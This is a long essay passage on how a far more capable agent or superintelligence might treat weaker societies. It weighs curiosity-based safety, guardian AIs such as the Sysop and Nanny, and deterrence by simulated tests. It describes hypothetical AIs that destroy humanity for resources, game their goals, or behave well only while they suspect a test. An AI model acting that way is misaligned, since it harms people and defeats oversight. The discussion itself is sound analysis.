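The futurist John Smart extends the argument to civilisations of any age. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that advanced civilisations retreat into ever smaller and denser forms, and eventually into something like a black hole, instead of spreading outwards. Smart explains in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) that they might meet there and compare what each has learned. Each would bring incomplete but locally unique knowledge, so the meeting would be most useful if they had developed differently.

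A message would make the civilisations that receive it more alike. The stars are too far apart for much conversation, so Smart expects most messages to go one way. He suggests that advanced civilisations might therefore come to see sending messages or probes as wrong, which would explain why we hear nothing.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much a little similarity can cost. Suppose an agent averages the answers of *n* equally reliable civilisations to the same hard question. Let ρ measure how closely their errors go together, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they are identical. The average is then as accurate as one from

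*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent civilisations.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Number of independent civilisations that 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | about 50 |
| 0.1 | about 9 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

So even weak influences could destroy most of the value of having many civilisations, if they pushed all of them towards the same mistakes. A short greeting would hardly do that, because it tells its recipients little except that somebody sent it. A broadcast encyclopedia would be much more likely to make civilisations alike.

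The formula covers only questions with a shared answer, and contact can also create variety. After Japan opened its ports in the 1850s, Van Gogh and other European painters learned from Japanese prints and made pictures that neither tradition had produced alone. Smart also admits that there is little science to prove or disprove his beliefs about where intelligence is heading. But the diversity argument requires only that civilisations eventually exchange what they know, with or without black holes. If they never do, nobody else benefits from the differences they preserved.

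### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has based a plan for safe AI on the hope that a curious agent would want to keep humanity around. Introducing his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because a superintelligence would find a world with humans much more interesting than one without them. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that humanity is probably more interesting than all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI taught to be good could easily become the opposite.

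In a fuller version on the quotation site Quotewise, Musk says that an AI that cares about beauty as well as truth and curiosity "will care about us". The blogger Zvi later concluded, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

The comparison with empty planets is also too favorable to humanity, because an agent that could rearrange matter would compare humanity with whatever else it could make from the same atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another online supplement to their book, that for almost any set of preferences, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that he doesn't know whether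 humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, but he suspects that after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI would want to study lizard-people.

Even if humans were the most interesting thing available, the agent might not want the people alive now, or might not want them to be free. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* compares us to chickens. Farmers who mainly wanted eggs bred hens that laid faster and kept them in whatever conditions produced eggs most cheaply. An agent that wanted "truths" from people might likewise breed and house them for that purpose. Interest in a species can also lead people to kill it. In 1844, hunters killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, a flightless seabird, for a collector who wanted specimens.

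A superintelligence might not feel curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that an agent can instead calculate how much a piece of information would help it get what it wants. The observer did this when it weighed whether to wait before using its untested treatment. Such an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to gain much. In their example, an agent that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake uses up one galaxy trying recipes, then turns all the other galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe it found.

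Training an AI to be curious might also produce a different goal that looks like curiosity in tests. Alexander imagines one AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and finds this easiest if the solar system is empty, and another that values complexity but counts random noise as more complex than people.

These replies show that curiosity wouldn't guarantee anyone a good life, but it could still offer some protection. An agent that wants to know what humans will do next has a reason not to kill them all, though that reason is weaker if the agent has other good ways to find out.

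### Four ways to study a port

Suppose the observer cares about nothing except understanding the port. It could watch unseen, run a controlled experiment, take samples or build a simulation.

An agent that only watches a society learns what it does when left alone, but often not why. Feeding bananas to the chimpanzees at Gombe may have changed the behavior that researchers were there to study. An observer in orbit avoids that problem, but only if it also leaves a plague untreated, even though the people below may badly need its help. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see what the disease would do to them. Its doctors withheld penicillin even after it had become the standard treatment, because curing the men would have ended the study.

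Experiments identify causes better than observation does. The observer could cure the plague in ten towns, leave it untreated in ten similar towns and compare the results. The treated towns would benefit, but an observer that cared only about knowledge might just as readily cause a famine to study its effects. Alexander suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. In John Ball's "laboratory" variant of the zoo hypothesis, Earth is part of some kind of experiment. The experimenter would also have a reason to control much more than the treatment. For example, it might close the roads, because traders who carried the cure to untreated towns would ruin the comparison.

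The observer could copy every book in the port's library overnight without harming or alerting anyone, but taking people as samples can do terrible harm. In 1897, the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inuit from Greenland to the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where anthropologists wanted to study them. Four died of tuberculosis within about a year, and the museum kept their bones. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that valued its history might store human brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive. But a record shows only what the port was like when the observer made it, so it can't by itself show what the port would have done next.

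| Research design | What the observer learns | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Watching unseen | What the society does by itself, but often not why | They keep their own way of life, and suffer disasters the observer could have prevented |
| Controlled experiment | Which causes have which effects | Some may benefit, while others go without help or suffer deliberate harm |
| Taking samples | What the society is like at one moment, in great detail | Nothing if the observer copies books, but captivity or death if it takes people |
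| Simulating | What might happen in many possible histories, if the model is accurate | The observer may no longer need them, and any simulated people may suffer too |

### What it would cost to replay evolution

Simulation is the greatest threat to the knowledge argument because it might supply independent discoveries without an original society. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that replaying evolution within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, assuming the simulation covered 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

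A computer that used the Sun's whole output might perform about 10⁴² operations a second if it were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as today's best chips. It would finish Bostrom's task in between a fraction of a millisecond and a century.

A more specific calculation covers only the last 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds. It assumes that 10²² animals are alive at any time, most of them nematode worms and arthropods, and that simulating each one's nervous system takes 10¹⁰ operations a second on average. One replay would then need

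10²² × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ operations

Evolution depends so much on chance that one replay would say little about what usually happens, so the agent might want a great many.

| Simulation | Time on a computer powered by the whole Sun |
|---|---|
| One replay at the level of neurons | About 18 days |
| A million replays at the level of neurons | About 50,000 years |
| One replay at the level of molecules, at a billion times the cost | About 50 million years |

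These figures cover only nervous systems, not the weather, the oceans or the rest of the animals' bodies. An agent could also use much less computation by simulating a few thousand people in detail and only sketching their surroundings. But if simulating at the level of neurons is detailed enough, it seems that an established agent would have enough computing power and one that has only just started would have far too little.

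Each of these replays would produce a different history from the port's, with different species and perhaps no people. That hardly matters to an agent that wants to know how intelligent life usually develops, and it might even suit one that wants discoveries nobody has influenced. But an agent that wants to know what this particular port will do next has to start the simulation from very detailed measurements of it, and small errors in them could soon make the results useless.

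The agent also can't be sure its simulation is accurate without comparing it with something real. If its theory of the brain is wrong, all million replays may share the mistake, so they are less independent than they look. An undisturbed society is therefore still useful as a check.

A simulation good enough to yield real discoveries might contain beings who can suffer. If so, an agent that left a planet undisturbed but simulated its history a million times would do little to prevent suffering.

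### How long curiosity would protect anyone

An observer with no motive except knowledge would leave the port undisturbed as long as

*K* − *S* > *B*

where *K* is the value of what the undisturbed port can still teach it, *S* is what it could learn from the best substitute after paying for it, and *B* is what it could learn by putting the port to some other use, such as an experiment. With invented values of 100 for *K*, 30 for *S* and 20 for *B*, the port is safe by a wide margin.

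But the margin will probably shrink. Every year of watching gives the observer more data for its simulations, which raises *S*, and leaves it with less to find out, which lowers *K*. If *S* rises to 70 and *K* falls to 80, the port is no longer worth leaving alone. The port might slow this down by changing in ways the observer can't predict, since a society that invents a new science or religion every century leaves more to learn than one that stays the same. But its people can't do this deliberately, because they don't know they are being watched or what would interest the observer.

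Once the port reaches Kuiper and Morris's turning point, it can meet the observer without giving up its own research, so silence no longer protects anything the observer wants. Contact might then lead to a long and useful exchange, or it might be brief if the observer found that it had already guessed the answers to its remaining questions.

Curiosity therefore gives an observer reason to leave a society undisturbed only while doing so lets it learn something it couldn't learn more easily another way. Even then, the observer would have no reason to cure the plague unless it threatened to end the society, or to change it so much that the observer would learn less. Once its simulations were good enough for most purposes, the observer might keep some real societies to check them against, but it would probably need only a few.

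## How could a benevolent agent help beings who cannot understand its options?

A kind observer would cure the plague for the sake of the people in the port, whereas a merely curious one would do so only to protect its research. The kind observer would have little trouble knowing what the people wanted, because sick people nearly always want to recover. But an agent so much more capable than they are would also have options that they couldn't imagine, or understand if it explained them. It couldn't find out whether people wanted those options by asking them.

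### Humans who serve ants

No human can give an example of an option that humans could never think of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem by making humans the more capable party. The chapter is about alignment, or getting an AI to act as people want. Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans, and writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve them. These humans try to do what ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it, which may differ from what a human would think is good for ants.

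In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. Then ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have wanted them to, so they go on with their usual tasks while the colonies collapse. The other memoirs describe attempts to improve on this approach.

| What the humans may do | What goes wrong | The way of guiding a stronger agent |
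|---|---|---|
| Jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They know nothing about disease, and an epidemic destroys colonies | Training for particular tasks |
| Anything that increases their satisfaction at killing anteaters near a colony | They breed anteaters on vast farms and drop them beside the ants | Giving the agent a reward to maximise |
| Study anything, but do only the old jobs for the ants | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it | Training by demonstration, or a ban on acting on theories the ants can't understand |
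| Study anything, and tell the ants what they learn | They can report food and predators but can't explain infection | An AI that only answers questions |
| Study anything, and act in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse | Limits on the kinds of action the agent may take |
| Anything that leaves the ants and their hills as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting ants, who can never leave Earth | Putting certain "sacred" concepts beyond change |
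| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues about what that is, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light | Learning preferences from behaviour |

Stories about badly designed AI often involve a mistake that its makers should have foreseen, such as building a machine that makes everything into paper clips. The ants, however, could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. They would notice only that anteaters kept appearing and that humans kept killing the anteaters, and they might even be grateful.

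A rule against humans doing anything the ants can't understand would prevent anteater farms, but it would also prevent humans from curing the ants with an antifungal, which ants understand no better. Conitzer also doubts that such a rule would keep the ants safe. Humans allowed only to lead ants from place to place could still lead them towards an anteater, then kill the anteater at the last moment.

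Another remedy would be to let the ants judge results instead of methods. They can't evaluate an antifungal, but they can presumably tell whether ants are dying. In the port this would work fairly well, because nobody needs a theory of germs to see that patients are getting better. It would work less well for side effects that people can't perceive or that appear a century later. Judging by a single result could also go wrong, since humans who cared only about the number of living ants might keep them all in jars.

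The ants with the sacred hills do much better. Their humans watch for new diseases, prepare for meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and plan to move Earth to safety as the Sun changes. Conitzer accepts that some readers would settle for this. But it uses a whole universe's resources for one species on one planet. The ants might also have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but the humans can't ask them and aren't allowed to experiment.

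The council in the last memoir exists to answer questions like that one. It has given up trying to discuss them with the ants and interprets their behaviour instead, but its members disagree. Conitzer suspects that some of the questions have no answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be the same sort of creature. The council might decide to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

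### Smaller gaps than the one between humans and ants

Conitzer doesn't claim the seven memoirs cover every possibility, and leaves out improving the ants' brains. The chapter also suggests that many alignment researchers have a different kind of AI in mind. It might be only somewhat cleverer than human experts, so that people could still follow its decisions with a lot of effort. It might understand some things less well than people do, but be dangerous because it is fast, good at engineering, or very good at imitating people. It might not be superintelligent itself but be able to build an AI that is. Or it might understand everything except what it is like to be human.

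Conitzer finds it implausible that human intelligence is already close to the maximum, since humans appeared so recently. Quantum physics may be a sign of our limits, because people still have no good intuitive grasp of it a century after its discovery. But patients can decide sensibly whether to have an MRI scan without knowing any of the quantum physics behind it.

Ants can't make such a decision about an antifungal, but people can ask questions and teach each other things none of them knew before. The port's physicians could learn the germ theory of disease in a few years, so the ants are a poor model for the port's decision about a cure. They are a better model for decisions like the one about the ten-thousand-year treaty, which the port's people could hardly understand.

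### Haley's metalaw

Lawyers have proposed that visitors to another intelligent species should follow that species' wishes. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, traces the proposal to the American space lawyer Andrew Haley. At a congress in Rome in 1956, Haley called for a "metalaw" to govern relations between different intelligent species. He thought the Golden Rule, to treat others as we would like them to treat us, could be disastrous between species because what suits one might destroy the other. His Great Rule was to treat others as they would have us treat them.

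To follow this rule, a visitor has to find out what the others want, and trying to find out may harm them. Haley proposed forbidding visits until the two sides had communicated intelligibly and an authority was satisfied that neither would suffer physical or psychological harm. He later added that a ship should wait for an invitation to land. These conditions protect a society that can talk to the visitor by radio. The port has no radio, so the conditions would keep the observer away while the plague ran its course.

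George Robinson, another space lawyer, asked who decides what counts as harm. If the visitor decides, it will use its own standards, and if the other side decides, the visitor loses its say in a matter that concerns both. S. W. Greenwood pointed out that an alien might want an astronaut to hand over his vehicle, equipment and crew. Such demands are less dangerous to a very powerful agent, but granting them may do great harm to other people, since the king of the port might ask the observer to sink a rival's fleet.

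Later writers tried to set limits, and Freitas collects dozens of their proposals. The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan held in 1968 that helping another species is an ethical principle but not a legal one, and that each species may defend itself. Two years later he published eleven metalaws based on Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on rules that everyone could follow. The metalaws apply only between parties that can detect each other, so they don't cover an observer in hiding.

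In 1975, Barbra Moskowitz proposed that any form of life may accept or reject changes that others offer it, free from duress, temptation or threat. Offering a dying person a cure on those terms would be hard, because the offer is bound to tempt them.

In 1960, Bueckling proposed limiting metalaw to beings capable of moral decisions and giving humans the status of "overseer" over creatures that, like insects, are individually incapable of them. Under this proposal, the Great Rule would not protect Conitzer's ants. A superintelligence might put humans in the same category, so the rule could stop protecting them when they needed it most.

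### Three standards of help

Haley's rule doesn't specify whether to go by what others ask for or by what they would want if they knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the difference with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A does what Fred says but doesn't get him what he wants. The helper could instead tell Fred about box B, let him look inside both boxes, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

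A helper can follow Fred's requests or his extrapolated preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew more and reasoned better. It can also ignore both and do whatever it judges would most improve his welfare, which may not involve diamonds.

Conitzer thinks the helper's own measure would be easier to trust if moral realism is true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong. A superintelligence would probably be better than humans at discovering those facts. But people might not like them. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

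Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on the extrapolated preferences of all humanity, wherever they agree strongly enough. He distinguished three ways such a preference can be doubtful. It may be distant, meaning the person would need years of education to accept it or could never understand it. It may be unpredictable, because the person could develop in several directions. Or it may be contradictory, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one.

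The more doubtful the preference, the less the agent should do to fulfil it, though it should still take warnings seriously. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but not to fill our lives with it now.

### An offer to end ageing

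To see how the three standards differ, imagine an agent that can safely stop people from ageing. If it goes by requests, people's answers will depend heavily on how it asks. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in 2013, 56 per cent said they would not want treatments that let them live dramatically longer, though 68 per cent thought most other people would choose to live to 120 or more. Futurism reports a survey of about 900 American adults in which 33 per cent would take a pill to live forever at their current age, 42 per cent would not, and the rest were unsure. But *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of 1,000 American adults said they would pause their biological age if they could, while only 9 per cent saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat.

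An agent that went by requests could treat everyone who asked, but requests can also concern other people. In the Pew survey, 51 per cent thought much longer lives would be bad for society, and some of them might ask the agent to treat nobody.

If the agent goes by its own measure of welfare, what it does will depend on that measure. An agent that counts years of healthy life would stop ageing in everybody, perhaps by adding something to the water, like the Swedes in Walzer's example. One that counts how many different people get to live might leave ageing alone to make room for more births. One that cares only about preventing illness might keep people healthy until they died suddenly at 85. Many people might be content with that, since 64 per cent of McKeever's respondents would accept a shorter life without decline.

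Extrapolated preferences are harder to find out, but a survey can show how people's answers change when one assumption changes. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people how long they wanted to live. If only their mind or only their body stayed young, about 65 per cent chose 85, the shortest option. If both stayed young, about 80 per cent chose 120 or more, and over half of those wanted to live indefinitely. This suggests that many people turn down a longer life because they expect to spend the extra years in mental or physical decline.

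The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. In a second survey of 1,500 people, a guarantee of good health raised the share who wanted to reach 120 from 57 to 74 per cent. Donner and colleagues also wanted more money for research on ageing, and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. Still, the effect was in the same direction in both surveys.

The hard cases are people who refuse for other reasons. The table compares three people who turn the treatment down, assuming that the agent itself measures outcomes in years of healthy life.

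| Why the person refuses | By requests | By the agent's measure | By extrapolated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects decades of frailty | Leave her alone | Treat her | Explain, after which she will probably accept |
| He has heard every argument and still thinks a life should end | Leave him alone | Treat him | Leave him alone, unless he would change his mind on reflection |
| She would be glad of the treatment, but only after living for two centuries | Leave her alone | Treat her | Perhaps treat her |

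The woman would need two centuries to change her mind, and she can get them only by accepting the treatment she refuses. Yudkowsky thinks humans should not act on such distant preferences for each other, because we predict them badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks we should accept the friend's decision. He accepts that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might predict her far better. But she could not tell whether its prediction was correct or an excuse for overruling her.

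There may also be no fact about what someone would want. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old baby. Its mind doesn't contain the aim of becoming an adult, which comes from its genes and parents. An agent that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a strange, superintelligent infant. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that the method would be extremely hard to carry out and that human values may not converge. It also says Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still presents the proposal as his goal for a very advanced AI, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align such an AI on complicated targets.

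The agent can avoid most of these disputes by offering an anti-ageing treatment that people can understand, decline and later stop. Anyone who regrets taking it can start ageing again, but a death at 85 caused by a misunderstanding can't be reversed. Even a voluntary treatment affects those who decline it, though. They may have to compete for jobs with people who have 150 years of experience, and they will know that their friends expect to outlive them by centuries.

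### Better rules or constant rescue

The agent also has to decide whether to help people one at a time or to change the conditions under which everyone lives. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) approaches this question through the law. Courts follow earlier decisions, even when a judge could think of a better one, because people can't plan without knowing what the law will be. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should be predictable for the same reason.

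Very strong help can go wrong in two ways. What people do can stop affecting the outcome, or people can rely on the help so much that they stop trying. As an example of the second, some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never do much with their lives, even though they are free to.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with an AI that wants you to end up with at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Although you earned almost all of the money, your work made no difference to how rich you became, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. If it instead gave you $1 million whatever you did, it would be helping you more but controlling the outcome less.

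| What the AI predicts you will earn | Your total if it tops you up to $1 million | Your total if it gives you a flat $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

One reader objected that your choice still decides whether you get rich through work or idleness. If you don't mind how you came by the money, it's odd to mind how the AI decided what to give you. This reply is reasonable for money but less convincing for work that people do for its results. A physician in the port could fairly complain if the observer secretly saved every patient she failed to cure, because her skill would then make no difference to who lived.

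Yudkowsky proposes giving people a world with better rules, which they can understand and use for their own purposes, and otherwise leaving them alone. People already treat gravity this way. They learn how it works and design aeroplane wings accordingly, rather than praying to it to spare the aeroplane. In his 2004 essay, he had already named ageing as a rule of the present world he would like to change.

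In the port, the observer could wipe out the plague bacterium everywhere, or it could save the patients whose families prayed hardest. Wiping out the bacterium would end the plague and leave everything else up to the people, whereas answering prayers would soon lead them to put their effort into praying instead of into medicine and clean water.

Some useful rules can't be as simple as gravity. A rule that makes murder impossible needs something to tell murder from self-defence, and whatever does that is already a kind of judge. One reader of the essay worried that rules about what humans care for would be so complicated that only an intelligence could run them. Another replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the mind that produced them. But people would also have to predict how that mind would apply the rules to hard cases.

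The case against constant rescue, like Hick's defence of hardship, is strongest where people would survive without being rescued. If the observer repaired every badly built ship at sea, careful shipbuilders would have no advantage over careless ones and might soon disappear.

This matters much less to the people who would die. A sailor who drowns at twenty loses perhaps fifty years of choices, so letting him drown is a poor way to protect the importance of his choices. He probably didn't build the ship either, so he would die because of someone else's decision. One reader of *Free to Optimize* therefore suggested preventing the worst harms, such as accidental death and illness, and otherwise leaving people to have fun.

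If people knew that nobody could drown, they might build worse ships and sail in worse weather. The observer could keep its rescues secret, but Yudkowsky rejects this kind of trick because people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do. The observer should instead save the crew openly and let the ship and cargo sink. Shipowners would then still have a good reason to build their ships properly, because losing one would ruin them.

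### Guardians with limited powers

Some writers have proposed that an AI should look after humanity as an adult looks after children. In Fortune (2025), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that technology companies should give their systems "maternal instincts", because the only case he knows of a more intelligent being under the sway of a less intelligent one is a mother with her baby. But a baby's influence is mostly limited to things it can cry about. Its mother decides nearly everything else, including where the family lives. Two older proposals are more specific about what the guardian may do.

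Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for the whole solar system. Yudkowsky developed the idea in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans live as software in separate, peaceful communities. He doubted that they would stay peaceful. If every new superintelligence started its own community, sooner or later one of them would attack the rest of the solar system. With a 1 per cent chance of this each time, the chance of creating 100 superintelligences without an aggressor would be

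0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

and the chance for 500 would be less than 1 per cent. Perfect defences would create a different problem, because somebody could torture trillions of people behind them and nobody could get in to stop it.

The Sysop would prevent both. It would also stop anyone from creating a mind on a home computer in order to torment it. Otherwise it would leave people alone. You could do whatever you liked with the matter you owned, but if you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, you would get an "illegal operation" error. Each person could take an equal share of the solar system and live as software, or stay on Earth in a human body.

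Yudkowsky lists several objections: that nobody can be trusted with so much power, that relying on a single system is unsafe, that no single moral rule should apply everywhere, and that the arrangement might cause more suffering among people who hate it than it prevents among others. He replies that a well-designed AI would consider these objections and, if they proved correct, set up independent civilisations instead. This reply helps only if the AI is already trustworthy, which the first two objections question. A single Sysop avoids the risk of creating hundreds of superintelligences, but if its makers get its goals wrong, nothing else will be strong enough to correct it. Even if its goals are right, everyone will have a master, however kind. The Sysop would also need to know which computer programs can suffer, and philosophers haven't settled that.

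The Sysop would be vastly superhuman and might last indefinitely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted something weaker and temporary. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Goertzel argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that smaller and smaller groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that humans can't keep watch on everyone. He also thought that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, and that a safe superintelligence would be much harder to build than a Nanny. The Nanny would therefore keep society stable while people worked out how to build something better.

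The Nanny would prevent any technology, including rival AIs, that threatened its ability to do its job. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It could not easily change its own goals or quickly make itself more intelligent, and it would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. Its instructions do not include running people's private lives or settling their ordinary political disputes, but everyone would live under its surveillance.

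Goertzel called the idea odious, but he thought the same of government, which he considered necessary. He admitted that the Nanny might misunderstand its goals, including the goal of listening to people who say it has misunderstood them. When one critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny had taken over, when it was too late to undo the mistake, Goertzel answered only "Oops." The Nanny's builders might also secretly program it to obey them, though he hoped that an open, international project would make this less likely.

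Other critics doubted there would be time. One reader of the article expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, so the Nanny might not be the strongest. AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. If they are right, the plan loses much of its appeal. Goertzel thought fixing an AI's goals would be fairly easy as long as it didn't rewrite itself, but his Nanny would still need to understand what a majority of people would oppose, which is a large part of the difficulty.

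The guardianship might also never end. Goertzel gave the Nanny 200 years, a number he admitted was fairly arbitrary, and suggested restarting it if people still hadn't found a safe way forward by then. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. Under the original plan, the Nanny would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, so people would still have a guardian after it left.

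## Would fear of a still stronger agent make a strong one hold back?

Yudkowsky's Sysop and Goertzel's Nanny would have nobody above them to correct their mistakes. But an agent can seldom be sure that it is the strongest. The observer over the port doesn't know whether a stronger agent is watching it, and it may one day be as helpless before another agent as the port is now. It therefore has a reason to follow the rule it would want that agent to follow. If it would hate to be destroyed for its raw materials, perhaps it shouldn't destroy the port to get the river.

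### Treating inferiors as you would like superiors to treat you

The science fiction writer Vinge (1993) worded the rule in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge credited this "Meta-Golden Rule" to the mathematician I. J. Good from a memory of the 1960s, but couldn't find where Good had stated it. Most of Vinge's friends didn't believe in the rule because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

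*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that helping others benefits the helper when they can return the favour or when it earns the helper a useful reputation. AIs far more capable than people might trade favours with each other and leave people out. The port can neither return the observer's favours nor punish it, so the observer gains nothing through ordinary reciprocity, and any reward for kindness has to come from a third party.

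A cautious agent might also grovel to the strong and bully the weak. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the astronomer Carl Sagan called this the Tin Rule. It is hard to defend on principle, and *2010 ET Encounter* (2010) asks whether people who eat other species on the grounds that humans are superior would accept superior extraterrestrials eating us. But an agent can do very well by being inconsistent. Fear of the strong protects the weak only if the strong care how the weak are treated, or if the agent's own conduct is evidence of how the strong will act.

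Van Belle (2026) gives the latest version of the rule in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, and calls it "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. A superintelligence that treats humans well can hope that its own more capable successor will treat it well in turn. This is one of eight principles that Van Belle lists. Van Belle has "high" confidence in it, but calls such ratings subjective and says no empirical evidence supports the list. Another of the eight, also rated "high", is that a superintelligence will put its own needs above ours.

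### Meeting someone stronger later

Chakrabarti (2025) revised an open letter that asks future AIs to spare humanity and gives them selfish reasons to do so. One is that extraterrestrials may be watching Earth, or may have picked up decades of its radio signals. If they later met an AI from Earth, they might know whether it had lived alongside its creators or replaced them, and trust it accordingly.

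Let *c* be the share of its resources that an agent gives up by sparing weaker beings, and *p* the chance that it would later lose everything for destroying them. If nothing else matters, it should spare them when *p* is greater than *c*. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) suggests a share of one millionth, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would still be the energy of about 100,000 stars. At that share, a chance of punishment just over one in a million would be enough to justify sparing them.

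But a stronger agent might prefer newcomers that clear away possible rivals. If *r* is the chance that mercy would cost the agent everything, it should spare the weak only when

*p* − *r* > *c*

An agent that knows nothing about the tastes of stronger agents has no reason to think *p* is larger than *r*, so the argument gives it no reason for mercy. Turchin replies that killing everyone and sparing humanity aren't symmetrical choices, because only an agent that spares humanity can change its mind later. This is a good reason to wait, but as with the untested plague treatment, waiting is useful only if the agent expects to learn something.

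The letter also mentions stronger agents that the AI itself creates. A probe a thousand light years away may develop different goals long before anyone can correct it. Chakrabarti suggests that an AI which spared its creators would help establish a norm that its own creations might follow. Designing the probes carefully seems safer than relying on such a norm, since a probe whose goals have changed enough for it to attack its maker may also have stopped caring about norms.

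### The possibility of a test

The observer might be living in a simulation that someone is running to see what the observer does to the port. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using this suspicion to deter a hostile AI. He promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A hostile AI could not then tell whether it was real or simulated. If there were 99 indistinguishable simulated copies for every real one, it should think it had a 99 per cent chance of being a copy.

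Turchin notes that a hostile AI may not believe the promise, because the friendly AI might never exist or might be unable to model the hostile one. His version therefore relies on any possible owner of a simulation, not just Nelson's friendly AI.

Whether the threat works also depends on what the agent wants. One that cares only about making real paper clips loses nothing when someone switches off its simulated factory. To influence it, the tester would have to reward good behaviour in the real world, for example by making some real paper clips. An agent that behaves well only because it may be in a test will stop behaving well once it is confident that it isn't in one.

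The agent also can't be sure what the test is for. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes judging an advanced AI partly by how it treats less capable agents, so at least some people would want the kind of test Nelson had in mind. But a simulator might instead be studying plagues and not care whether the agent is kind.

### Distant agents who reason alike

Suppose two people in separate rooms, unable to influence each other, can each give up £1 so that the other gets £10. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so each keeps the pound and ends up with £1. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the two people reason almost identically, each can take their own choice as evidence of the other's, so both give and each ends up with £10. As *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*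 explains, whether it is rational to follow the Golden Rule may depend on which theory one accepts.

The observer could reason in the same way about agents it will never meet. Let *q* be the chance that some stronger agent has it at its mercy. Let *d* be how much more likely that agent is to spare weaker beings if the observer spares the port than if it doesn't. If being destroyed would cost the observer everything, it should spare the port when

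*q* × *d* > *c*

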